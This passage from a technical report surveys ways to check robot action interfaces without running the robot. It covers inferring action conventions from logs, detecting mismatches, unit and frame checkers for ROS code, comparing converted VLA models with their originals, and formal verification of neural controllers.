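Developers of large models already run simple versions of these checks when they collect training data. The procedure in *UniWAM* (2026) smooths the state and action curves, finds the delay at which they match best, shifts one curve by that delay, and measures how often the two move in the same direction. It then excludes episodes with low agreement from training. This would remove the log with the reversed axis without identifying that flipping one sign could have made it usable.

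A different check uses forward kinematics, which calculates the hand's pose from the joint angles. In *Making two action heads agree* (2026), the calculated orientation differed from the expected one by 87 to 99 degrees because two definitions of the hand's frame differed by a constant 90 degrees. After the developers corrected this and retrained, the discrepancy fell to 6.7 degrees. The check needs a model of the arm and a clear definition of the recorded pose. An engineer would need it most when the metadata are ambiguous, but *UniWAM*'s procedure skips it in those cases.

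### How ActionABI infers a convention

Attri (2026), in *ActionABI*, presents a program that tries to recover the whole convention from a log and declines to answer if the evidence is too weak. It considers a finite set of conventions, each of which specifies:

- which number drives which axis
- the sign of each number
- the scale of each number, chosen from 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2
- whether the numbers are changes, absolute poses or velocities
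- whether the frame is fixed to the robot's base or to the tool
- the lag, in whole steps, before the robot responds
- whether the gripper value is inverted

For six axes of motion, the order, signs and scales alone allow 720 × 64 × 46,656 combinations, or about 2.1 billion. The program can avoid testing each one because the total error is the average of the errors on the separate axes. It finds the best sign and scale for each pairing of a number with an axis, then compares the 720 orders.

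To score a convention, the program decodes each logged action and subtracts the motion that followed. For changes of pose with a lag of ℓ steps, this residual is

r = decoded action at t − (s at t+ℓ+1 − s at t+ℓ)

where s is the measured state. For absolute poses, the term in brackets is just the state at t+ℓ+1. A residual up to a limit δ counts as ½r² and a larger one as δ(|r| − ½δ), so that a single glitch in a sensor doesn't dominate the result. The program computes the average on held-out episodes, which it has set aside for scoring.

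ActionABI resamples the held-out rows many times and calculates a 95% interval for the gap in loss between the best convention and each rival. If the interval includes zero, the rival stays in a set of equally supported answers. Without this test, choosing the convention with the lowest loss would be arbitrary on the diagonal log. The program certifies a field, such as the target type, only if no rival value for it remains. It emits a converter, which is code that translates the logged actions into a known convention, only if it has certified each required field or can safely use a default for it.

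Resampling accounts for random noise but not for errors that are always in the same direction. If an arm consistently moves less than commanded, more data only makes the wrong scale look more certain. Attri therefore added a guard that estimates this bias from the residuals and makes the program abstain when the bias is large.

### Tests with known answers

The first test used 100 artificial logs. The motion was sufficient to identify the convention in 75 of them and insufficient in the other 25.

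| Method | Wrongly certified | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lowest loss | 25 | 0 |
| ActionABI | 0 | 25 |
| Use metadata only | 0 | 100 |

ActionABI abstained on the 25 cases where it should have. But the test conditions were the most favorable possible, because the logs followed conventions on ActionABI's list and had no systematic bias.

The second test was more realistic. Attri took a policy trained to pick up a cube in the ManiSkill simulator, ran it under 45 hidden conventions and recorded 90 traces, half showing the policy at work and half showing random motion. The table gives the share of correct answers when the program had to choose a single answer.

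| Field | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Order of the axes | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Target type | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Lag | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Scale | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Before the correction, the program handled lag incorrectly. For a lag of two steps, it compared one command with the movement over three steps. The corrected program does much better on traces with lag but worse on those without, where accuracy on the order fell from 0.92 to 0.72. In smooth motion, one step looks much like the next, so a lag of one step is hard to distinguish from none.

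The accuracy of 0.80 on the order is the share of axes placed correctly, not the share of conversions that would be usable. A robot with two of its six axes swapped still scores 0.67, because the other four are right.

The program identified the scale only somewhat more often than the 0.17 expected from guessing among six values. The simulated arm typically moved about 0.6 times as far as the true scale implied, and the program could not separate this shortfall from the scale, as in the 1.1-centimeter example. Before the correction, the program identified the target type in 91% to 95% of the traces from the policy but only 45% to 65% of those from random motion.

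These figures come from tests in which ActionABI had to give an answer. When it was allowed to abstain, it initially made four false certifications on the same traces, and none after Attri added the guard. Because the need for the guard became clear from these traces, the second result does not independently confirm that the guard works. The set of conventions ActionABI retained also included the true one for only 39% of the traces, so users cannot rely on the set to contain the right answer. In one trace, between 50 and 56 conventions remained however many episodes the program processed, and at one point the true one dropped out.

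### The audit of 35 datasets

Attri then ran ActionABI on 35 public datasets in LeRobot's format and compared its answers with 139 labels taken from the datasets' documentation, which the program did not see.

| Outcome | Labels |
|---|---|
| Abstained | 115 |
| Partial answer, consistent with the documentation | 12 |
| Single answer, matching the documentation | 5 |
| Several equally good answers, consistent with the documentation | 4 |
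| Partial answer, with a doubtful frame | 3 |
| Contradicted the documentation | 0 |

ActionABI made only five certifications, all of them correct. Each was of an absolute target, two for versions of the same simulated pushing task and three for one family of low-cost arms. ActionABI did not certify a sign, an axis order or a gripper direction for any dataset. With so few certifications, its true error rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

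The metadata-only method made no false certifications in the 100-case test, but it settled only 5 of 139 questions. A program that never answers would also make no false certifications, so that count is informative only alongside the number of questions settled. The strict rule for converters makes the method even less useful, because a single unresolved field blocks the conversion.

The first run of the audit contradicted the documentation of one dataset, Berkeley RPT. ActionABI reported that absolute and episode-relative targets fitted equally well, while the documentation correctly described the actions as changes in the joint angles. The arm had hardly moved in part of the data, and the program's rule did not account for its scores, which favored changes over absolute targets by a wide margin (an error of 0.353 against 0.926). Velocities also scored 0.353. When the frame rate is constant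 and the scale is free, they must score the same as changes, because a velocity is then the change divided by a fixed number. Attri corrected the rule, and the program now abstains on this dataset.

The audit was more useful for finding datasets that need a closer look. The documentation of one, `taco_play`, describes its actions as absolute, but its motion fits changes of pose better. Another stores seven numbers per action, although its specification describes four. Both datasets come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection that many VLAs train on. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that converting this collection's actions to a common seven-number format did not remove the differences in frame and control type. Attri examined 15 of the collection's datasets and found that a later conversion had replaced the descriptive field names in all of them with labels such as `motor_0`.

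A shorter list of candidates can make motion far more informative. In *ActionShift*, a companion benchmark by Attri, a method given the nine conventions in use identified the right one from the robot's responses well enough to succeed in 93% of cube-picking episodes. Adding a few deliberate test motions raised this to 99%. A neural network trained to identify the convention without such a list succeeded in none. These methods used the robot's responses while it ran, so they are not static checks, but an engineer with an old log can apply the same idea. If the laboratory that made the log used only three conventions, the engineer should compare only those three.

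### Conflicting gripper conventions

The documentation that Attri collected describes at least five incompatible meanings for the gripper number:

| Datasets | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, SO-100 and SO-101 arms | 1 | 0 |
| Berkeley MVP and RPT | 0 | 1 |
| UR5, Jaco, RoboTurk and NYU door opening | −1 or 0 | 1 |
| Taco Play | −1 | 1 |
| TOTO | True | False |

LIBERO and MetaWorld use a continuous gripper value between −1 and 1, but the documentation Attri quotes for them doesn't specify whether higher values open or close the gripper. A value of 1 opens the gripper in the first row and closes it in the next three. Rescaling every dataset to the same range would hide this conflict, but the same value would still open the gripper in some datasets and close it in others.

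ActionABI abstained on the gripper for every real dataset because its observations were hand poses, which can be the same whether the fingers are open or closed. This is a limit of the measurement, and recording finger positions as well can improve the results. When Attri added them in *ActionShift*, the success rate rose from 0% to 54% in one group of cases.

### Detecting a departure from known-good logs

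A laboratory that has some recordings it trusts can ask an easier question, which is whether a new recording follows the same convention. Zhu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, trained a detector for this purpose. It learns how the state s, the action a and the resulting change of state Δ normally occur together, using a mixture of four multidimensional bell curves. It then scores each new transition by

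−log p(Δ | s, a),

which is large if the change was improbable given the state and the action. Zhu and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate correct episodes, so that about 2.5% of correct transitions exceed it.

They tested five faults: halving all motion, swapping two axes, reversing one axis, dividing rotations by 57.3 (the factor between degrees and radians) and reversing the gripper. The altered actions all stayed within the normal range, so a range check would pass them. To identify the fault, the detector tries undoing each of the five and picks the version that makes the transition most probable. In the first row of the reversed log, a command of 0.5 is followed by a movement of −0.55 centimeters. Undoing a reversal changes the command to −0.5, which makes the pair consistent with the correct logs.

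On ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with 432 episodes, the results at a false-alarm rate of 2.5% were:

| Score | Faulty transitions detected | Right fault selected |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a linear prediction | 46.1% | 92.7% |
| Probability of s, a and Δ together | 61.0% | 95.8% |
| Probability of Δ given s and a | 65.7% | 94.6% |

The second score also reacts to states and actions that are merely unusual, which may be why it detects fewer faults than the third. Zhu and colleagues chose the thresholds for this comparison afterward to make the false-alarm rates equal. With a threshold fixed in advance, the third score detected 65.0% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 2.85%.

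These rates are per transition, so at LIBERO's 20 steps per second, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. A single alarm is therefore not a reason to reject a log. But a wrong convention affects the whole recording, so an engineer could look for a rise in the share of transitions that raise an alarm, from about 3% to about 65%. The method also takes little compute. Zhu and colleagues fitted 1,000 of these models and scored them in 40 seconds on one processor.

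Each test transition paired an altered action with the movement that the original action had produced. This reasonably imitates a mislabeled log, but not a robot that carries out the altered command. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the recorded movement with a learned estimate of the robot's response, the second score's median detection rate on LIBERO fell from 64% to 24%.

### Where detection fails

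Results outside LIBERO were mostly poor. These tests used the second score or earlier ones, because Zhu and colleagues have tested the third score only on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Test | Faulty transitions detected |
|---|---|
| DROID, 100 episodes | 2% to 9%, depending on the fault |
| HYDRA, three tasks | 11% to 12% |
| xArm, one task | 60% |
| LIBERO-Spatial, forward offset of 0.05 | 3% |

Of the 47 task labels in the DROID sample, 46 occur only once, so Zhu and colleagues had to pool the episodes instead of testing task by task. HYDRA has 570 episodes covering only three tasks, but detection was hardly better there. Zhu and colleagues tried several redesigns, none of which passed on any HYDRA task.

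The result for small offsets is more worrying in practice. The 3% detection rate is about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the detector adds almost nothing. In Tai's replays, a mean drift of 0.043 made most LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations fail. That drift was spread over several axes, so it is not strictly comparable to the offsets here, but errors of this size clearly matter and can go unnoticed in a log.

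Short delays were also hard to detect. When actions were delayed by one step, an earlier version of the detector found only 0.6 percentage points more faults than a check that ignored the motion. The advantage grew to 3.6 points at two steps, 29 at four and 92 at sixteen. A sixteen-step delay lasts 0.8 seconds, and an operator would probably see it.

### Acting on an alarm, a silence or an abstention

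On the LIBERO-Spatial figures, an alarm multiplies the odds of a listed fault by 65.7/2.5, or about 26. If one log in 20 had such a fault, an alarm on a randomly chosen transition would raise the probability from 5% to 58%. That justifies stopping to inspect the log, but not an automatic correction. When Zhu and colleagues removed the reversed axis from the list of known faults, the detector labeled 65% of the reversed transitions as swapped axes. Automatically correcting the supposed swap would have added a second error and left the axis reversed.

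A transition without an alarm multiplies the same odds by 34.3/97.5, or 0.35, and lowers the probability from 5% to about 2%. A long recording without an alarm is stronger evidence, though not in proportion to its length, because neighboring transitions are similar. This evidence concerns only the five listed faults. The odds barely change for a small offset, and the relation between command and movement may look normal under a joint-zero error that shifts states and absolute actions together. Zhu and colleagues state that the absence of an alarm cannot certify an interface, and their results on DROID and HYDRA support this.

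An abstention is a reason not to build a converter yet, but it does not suggest that the documentation is wrong. Most of the 115 abstentions in Attri's audit concerned conventions that the documentation stated plainly. An abstention is useful because it shows what evidence is missing. Resolving the gripper convention takes finger positions, resolving the axis order takes more varied motion, and resolving the scale takes the controller's settings or a calibration. Attri concludes that passive logs cannot settle the frame of reference and that the robot has to make deliberate test motions, such as the six that Hwang and colleagues use. If the source code that recorded the data still exists, reading it may answer all of these questions without moving the robot.

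## Static analysis of the software around the policy

Reading the source code can answer many questions about an action interface, but robot projects often have tens of thousands of lines, too many to read before every deployment. Static analysis automates part of this reading with a program that examines the code without running it. Compilers already do this when they reject code that adds a number to text. But they accept code that adds meters to millimeters, because they treat both as ordinary numbers.

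### Units and frames as types

Suppose a program should move the hand to a point just beyond a bowl:

```
distance  = 0.45    # meters
clearance = 30      # millimeters
target    = distance + clearance
```

The computer adds the two numbers and gets 30.45, although the right answer is 0.48 meters. A unit checker gives each variable a type that includes its unit and allows addition only between variables of the same type, so it rejects the third line until someone converts the clearance to meters. Multiplication combines units, so meters per second times seconds gives meters.

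A type can include the frame of reference too. A camera might report the bowl's position relative to the lens, while the arm's software measures positions from the base of the arm. Both positions are in meters, so a unit checker lets the program subtract one from the other. If the type includes the frame, the program must first transform the camera position into a base position. Applying the transformation twice is also an error, because it accepts only camera positions and the first application returns a base position.

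The same idea would catch a mistake specific to learned policies. The server that runs the network and the client that drives the robot may both contain code to decode normalized actions, and if both run it, each action is decoded twice. In the example from the first section, the forward output of 0.75 would become 0.45 and then 0.03, shrinking the commanded movement from 2.25 centimeters to 1.5 millimeters. If normalized and physical actions have different types, the checker rejects the second decoding.

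Few robotics developers use languages or libraries that track physical units. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum examined 213 open-source robot systems in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (2017). None used a programming language with built-in units, and only three used an optional C++ library that adds them. A checker for existing robot code therefore has to infer the units.

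### Three checkers for existing robot code

Ore and colleagues' tool, Phriky, checks programs written for ROS (the Robot Operating System), the most widely used framework for robot software. ROS programs exchange standard messages whose documentation gives the unit of each field. Ore and colleagues built a table of 246 such fields in three to four days. Phriky looks up the fields a program uses, carries their units through the calculations and reports any conflict. In the software of the Romeo robot, it found a distance formula that added meters to square meters. For a goal 0.3 meters away along one axis and 0.4 along the other, the true distance is 0.5 meters, but squaring only the first number gives √(0.09 + 0.4) = 0.7. The developers fixed the formula as soon as they heard about it.

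Many variables are never used with a ROS message, so *Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) also uses variable names as evidence. A variable called `linearSpeedXMps_`, for example, probably holds meters per second. Phys gives each clue a probability, combines the clues with the arithmetic in the code and picks the most likely unit. In 30 files it inferred units for 783 variables, compared with 302 for Phriky. It also found an error in a mobile robot's code, which subtracted a linear speed from the rotation rate of a wheel. The wheel turned in the right direction at the wrong speed, a symptom engineers often blame on the controller and try to fix by changing its gains.

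*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to coordinate frames. By ROS convention, a robot's body has its axes pointing forward, left and up, but some mapping software uses right, down and forward. In one project, the code converted positions to the second convention and never converted them back. A point one meter ahead then has the coordinates (0, 0, 1), which the rest of the robot's software interprets as one meter overhead. PhysFrame found the error by multiplying the fixed rotations in the code and comparing the resulting axes with the ROS convention.

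The developers of each tool judged its reports by hand:

| Tool | Code examined | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky, high confidence | 213 systems | 40 | 6 |
| Phriky, low confidence | The same 213 systems | 64 | 107 |
| Phys | 30 files | 54 | 2 |
| Phys | 60 further files | 156 | 34 |
| PhysFrame | 180 projects | 154 | 36 |

The 60 further files came from the 990 files, out of 28,484, in which Phys had reported something. The last two columns for those files therefore show how often a report is right, but not how common such errors are. Nobody knows how many errors Phriky and Phys missed, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a file has no such errors.

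PhysFrame's total also overstates how well it finds the errors that matter most for motion. Of its 154 correct reports, 129 concerned missing frame labels or misleading variable names. It reported 17 incorrect transformations, and only 8 of these were real. Part of the difficulty is that PhysFrame treats a 90-degree rotation in the code as a conversion between axis conventions, when it may instead describe a camera mounted sideways.

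Phys also treats centimeters and meters as the same unit, so it would accept an addition like the one at the start of this section. SA4U, a later checker for drone software, can distinguish millimeters from meters, but it needs information from running the program.

### Correct reports that are not bugs

A real unit mismatch can be harmless. Ore and colleagues showed eight examples of mismatches to ten people from six robotics laboratories. Of the 80 answers on whether a mismatch was problematic, 45 were yes, 27 were "maybe" and 8 were no.

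In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues studied why developers write the code that Phys flags. Phys had reported 180 mismatches in 115 files, and two researchers inspected 108 of those files. Only a minority of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes such as typos, and many others were deliberate. Some developers used one constant as the limit for both linear and angular speed, or stored an angle in a message field meant for a position. Others followed standard robotics practices that Canelas and colleagues think a checker should ignore.

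One example of standard practice from Canelas and colleagues is a robot that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. Its code computes the left wheel's speed as the forward speed minus the turning rate, which subtracts radians per second from meters per second. They call this mismatch inevitable, but it seems avoidable, because multiplying the turning rate by half the distance between the wheels gives consistent units and the right speed. If the wheels are 0.4 meters apart and their controller expects meters per second, leaving out this factor makes the robot turn five times as fast as commanded, an error that a checker would miss if it ignored this pattern.

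Controller gains are a better example of a harmless mismatch. The operational-space controller in the first section computes k_p(p_d − p) − k_v v. Both terms are accelerations, because k_p has the unit 1/s² and k_v has the unit 1/s. But the code contains the gains only as bare numbers, so the formula appears to subtract a speed from a distance. Someone has to declare the units of the gains before a checker can accept it.

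All three tools are also limited for VLAs because they analyze C++ code and depend on ROS conventions. VLA software is mostly written in Python, and each action is an array of unnamed numbers that mixes distances, angles and a gripper command, so a checker has almost nothing to infer units from. Developers could make units easier to check by converting the array into a record with named fields, units and a frame as soon as the network outputs it.

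### Misconfigurations in ROS

Software can also fail because of a wrong setting, even when the code is correct. A ROS system consists of separate programs that exchange messages over named channels, and configuration files determine which programs start and how they connect. In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, Canelas, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied configuration errors through questions on ROS Answers, for years the main ROS help forum. From 67,189 questions posted between 2011 and 2022, they selected 13,740 with accepted answers and relevant keywords. They then read randomly chosen questions until no new kinds of error appeared, which gave them 228 relevant questions.

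The result was 12 categories with 50 subcategories. The examples below differ in what a checker would have to know.

| Misconfiguration | Effect | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program sends on `imu/data`, another listens on `imu_data` | The second program waits forever | Code and configuration files |
| The sender uses radians per second, the receiver expects degrees per second | The receiver reads a turn as 57 times slower than it is | Units on both sides |
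| Wrong wheel radius | The robot misjudges how far it has driven | A measurement of the wheel |
| Message queue too short | The software drops camera images | Processing times on the robot's computer |

Canelas and colleagues also searched the main software-engineering and robotics venues from 2018 to 2022 for tools that detect or prevent these errors. They found 18 techniques, which together address 23 of the 50 subcategories. The other 27 (54%) had no tool, including every subcategory that concerns timing or the files that launch the programs. The figure of 23 is generous because it includes subcategories where a tool handles only some cases, but the search misses any tools published after 2022. The percentages count kinds of error, so they do not measure what share of actual mistakes a tool would catch.

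Some of these gaps are hard to close from files alone. You can't tell from a configuration file alone that its wheel radius or camera position is wrong, because the correct values depend on the physical wheel and on where the camera is mounted on the arm. The queue example depends on how quickly the computer processes images, which varies with the computer and what else it is running.

Some errors that appear at runtime can be predicted, at least in part, from a robot's settings. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade et al., 2023) describes a wheeled robot that stops half a meter from its target. It drives at 0.5 meters per second, and its sensor reports once per second, so its information can be a second old. An engineer could predict the half-meter error before the robot moves by multiplying its speed by the time between sensor reports. This calculation leaves out any extra delay when the computer is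 busy, which can only be found by running the robot. *CARE* looks for the cause of such failures by running the robot under many different settings and estimating the effect of each one.

### Policies written as programs

Some robot policies are programs instead of networks. An engineer or a language model writes a sequence of calls to functions such as `pick` and `place`, and each function carries out a whole movement. A static checker can read such a policy directly. The following program is meant to put a bowl in a drawer:

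```
pick("bowl")
open_drawer("top")
place("bowl", "top drawer")
```

Each function has a rule that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterward. On a robot with one gripper, `open_drawer` requires an empty hand. Suppose the first line of a program calls `pick` on a bowl and the second calls `open_drawer`. The checker assumes the hand starts empty, applies the effect of `pick`, and finds that the hand is holding the bowl when `open_drawer` is called. It rejects the program without simulating any motion. Swapping the first two lines fixes the error.

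If the program contains a branch, the checker has to follow both paths. A loop is harder because the number of repetitions may depend on the camera images. The checker then needs either a condition that holds after every repetition or a limit on the number of repetitions. It also assumes that each function behaves as its rule specifies, so a program can satisfy every rule and still fail to put the bowl in the drawer if the bowl slips out of the gripper.

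Code from a language model may also call functions that do not exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) examines invented library calls in general Python code and concludes that static analysis could detect at most 77% of them. One reason is that Python often doesn't fix a variable's type until the program runs. If a program writes `arm = connect()` and then `arm.move_linear()`, whether `move_linear` exists depends on what `connect` returns. Robot programs should be easier to check if they may use only a short list of approved functions, because the checker can reject any name not on the list.

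Code can call a function that exists but is wrong for the machine. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, built a checker for this error in Python code that language models write for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run equipment such as conveyors. The developer declares which controller the code is for. Before anyone runs the code, the checker compares each package the code imports with a graph of documented pairings and reports any package that uses another manufacturer's protocol.

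For comparison, Rashid and colleagues also looked for the error in human-written code and found it in none of the 28 files they could judge. They consider this sample too small to estimate how common the error is, and zero in 28 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The check also covers only the choice of package. A program with the right package can still send the wrong command, for example one that closes the gripper at the wrong moment.

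### Comparing a converted model with its original

Developers often convert a trained network before deployment so that it runs faster or fits on the robot's computer. To check whether the converted network still computes the same actions, an engineer can give both versions the same stored inputs and compare their outputs. Reading the converted code cannot show this, because the differences may come from rounding. The comparison runs the network, but this report still counts it as a static check because it involves no rollout.

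Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, use this method for software that runs eleven VLAs on different kinds of processor. They fix the weights, images, instruction and robot state. Many VLAs start from random noise and refine it into an action chunk, so they also fix the noise. If the original produces the actions Â and the converted model produces A, they report two errors:

e_max = max |A_i − Â_i|

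e_rel = ‖A − Â‖ / ‖Â‖

The first is the largest difference in any single number, and the second is the overall difference relative to the size of the original actions. They also compare intermediate results to locate a discrepancy, as Choi and colleagues do.

The check found an error in a converted version of SmolVLA, a small VLA. SmolVLA's vision encoder divides the image into patches, turns each patch's coordinates into a whole-number index, and uses the index to look up a learned vector that represents the position. Suppose coordinates just below 0.25 get index 7 and those starting at 0.25 get index 8. A coordinate that is 0.25 in one number format and 0.2499 in another then selects a different vector. In the converted model, this changed the actions by up to about 1.97. The largest change was in the gripper action and was enough to turn a command to close into a command to open. On one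 LIBERO-Object task, the converted model succeeded in 2 of 10 episodes. After it was changed to use the original's 16-bit format for the coordinates, the largest difference fell below 0.01 and the model succeeded in 9 of 10.

The size of the error predicts success poorly, as it did for drift. Nguyen and colleagues compressed GR00T N1.7 by storing its weights with fewer bits and ran 200 LIBERO-Object episodes with each version.

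| Version | Relative error | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0 | 196 |
| 8-bit | 0.004 | 197 |
| 4-bit, vision encoder unchanged | 0.048 | 190 |
| 4-bit, vision encoder also compressed | 0.049 | 195 |

The two 4-bit versions have almost the same error, and the gap between 190 and 195 could be chance. In another test, a much larger error did no visible harm. When the network refined its actions in one step instead of four, the relative error was 0.229 and one number changed by 0.93, but the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, compared with 98 with four steps.

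No conversion in these tests matched its original exactly, and even small rounding differences violate Tai's strict definition of equivalence, so an engineer has to choose a tolerance. The results above don't establish a safe tolerance, but they suggest looking at which number changed. A difference that reverses the gripper deserves investigation, even if the average error is small.

Agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't prove agreement on the rest. An input triggers the SmolVLA fault only if a coordinate lies close to a boundary. If 1% of inputs trigger a fault of this kind, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 randomly chosen inputs will all miss it. It takes about 300 inputs to bring that chance below 5%. A policy that runs its network at every step of a 280-step episode would trigger the fault about three times. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles what the robot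 will see. This is doubtful if the inputs all come from successful demonstrations, which may not include situations such as the robot being about to drop a bowl.

The comparison has to be repeated for each type of processor, because each may round differently. On Apple hardware, one model differed from the original by 0.002, but by 0.00008 once its vision and language parts used 32-bit numbers. Even after such checks, the converted GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 88% of LIBERO-Object episodes, compared with 99% for the original, and Nguyen and colleagues have not found the cause.

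## Mathematical proofs about the policy network and the robot's motion

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen set, even an infinite one, whereas a comparison on sample inputs can miss a rare fault. Some proofs show that the network never produces a forbidden action for any input in the set. Others show that the robot never enters a forbidden state over many steps, which also requires a model of how the robot responds to each action. The first kind may not rule out a collision, because a network can keep every speed command low and still drive the robot into a wall by repeating the same command.

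The command limits derived earlier from metadata are proven bounds on a single output. They hold for any network because they don't depend on the weights. Proving tighter bounds requires analyzing the weights.

### The verification query

For a network N, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the standard question as

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

where P describes the allowed inputs and Q the forbidden outputs. The query asks whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. If the verifier finds such an input, it has a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input. The problem is NP-complete, so for every known method the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

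Suppose a small wheeled robot is approaching a line on the floor. A network with two neurons converts its distance x from the line, in meters, into a speed v in meters per second:

v = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The robot drives at 1 meter per second when it is more than a meter from the line. Within a meter, its speed in meters per second equals its distance in meters, so it slows down as it approaches. The allowed distances run from 0 to 2 meters, and speeds above 1.5 meters per second are forbidden.

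Interval propagation calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for the speed is 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. The upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The calculation combines two values that never occur at the same distance: the first neuron's largest, at 2 meters, and the second neuron's smallest, at 1 meter or less.

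Splitting the distances into three pieces solves the problem:

| Distance (m) | First neuron | Second neuron | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The speed cannot exceed 1.5 in any piece, so the property holds for every distance from 0 to 2 meters. Another way to tighten the bounds is to keep each neuron's value as a formula in the distance x. Between 1 and 2 meters, the speed is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both methods by bounding the neurons with linear formulas and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every neuron doubles the number of pieces.

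### What network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in this year's VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its test problems, which include these:

| Network | Size | Inputs that one query covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | Ranges of five flight measurements |
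| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel |
| MetaRoom, indoor object classifier | 4 or 6 convolutional layers | Camera shifts of about 0.01 millimeters |

The size of the network is only part of the difficulty, because a query also needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs. That is easy for five flight measurements, but nobody has a formula that describes every image of a bowl near the edge of a table, so queries about images usually cover tiny changes to one stored picture. A proof that a classifier tolerates a camera shift of 0.01 millimeters is of little use for a wrist camera that moves several centimeters every second.

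Even these small sets can be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and the organizers know the answers for some of the test networks in advance.

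Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers analyze networks in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues now fix the software that checks counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. A proof about one version of a network isn't guaranteed to carry over to a version converted for another processor unless the property holds with a margin larger than the greatest possible conversion error. Sample comparisons like those in *vla.cpp* can only estimate that error.

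### Following the robot over several steps

To prove something about motion, the verifier has to connect the network to a model of the robot. Suppose the wheeled robot holds each speed for half a second:

x_next = x − 0.5v

Reachability analysis takes a set of starting positions and calculates, for each step, a set that contains every position the robot could reach. If none of these sets touches the forbidden region, the robot is safe for the steps analyzed. For example, suppose the robot starts between 0.6 and 1 meter from the line, and the region beyond the line (x < 0) is forbidden. In this range the robot's speed equals its distance from the line, so each step halves that distance.

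| Step | True range (m) | Range from intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.65 |

After two steps, the range from the interval calculation includes a position 25 centimeters past the line, which the robot can never reach. The calculation treats distance and speed as independent, so it includes the case where the robot is 10 centimeters away and driving at 0.7 meters per second. Substituting v = x before calculating the range gives the true values.

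Systems with several dimensions have another source of error, called the wrapping effect. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If the software draws a new box after every step, the excess keeps growing. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the inaccuracy of early tools to this effect. Newer tools use polynomials or more flexible shapes that preserve the relations between variables. A set that is too large can cause false alarms but never false assurance, because it still contains every position that the model allows.

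### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period. A barrier certificate covers all future steps at once. It is a function B of the robot's state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(x_next) ≤ 0 as well.

The robot therefore starts on the permitted side of a boundary and no step can take it across. For the wheeled robot, B(x) = −x works. B is zero or negative at every starting position, where x ≥ 0, and positive at every position beyond the line. If the robot is up to 1 meter from the line, its next position is 0.5x, which is not negative. If it is further away, its next position is x − 0.5, which is more than 0.5. So the robot never crosses the line, however long it runs.

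This proof depends on the action interface. If the controller holds each command three times as long as intended, then x_next = x − 1.5v, and a robot 1 meter from the line ends up half a meter beyond it. The network has not changed, and the speed it commands still never exceeds 1.5 meters per second, but the condition on the next step no longer holds.

For realistic robots, B is too complicated to guess, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B. Manganaris and colleagues warn that training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so the trained network may violate them elsewhere. A verifier therefore has to check all states. Since the last condition involves only one step, an ordinary network verifier can check it if the query includes the robot's equations of motion. VNN-COMP's *cersyve* problems pose this check for nine control tasks with two to six state variables,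 over each task's whole state space.

Another VNN-COMP problem concerns Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a target. It replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small trained network. A proof applies to this approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

### Verified neural controllers in 2026

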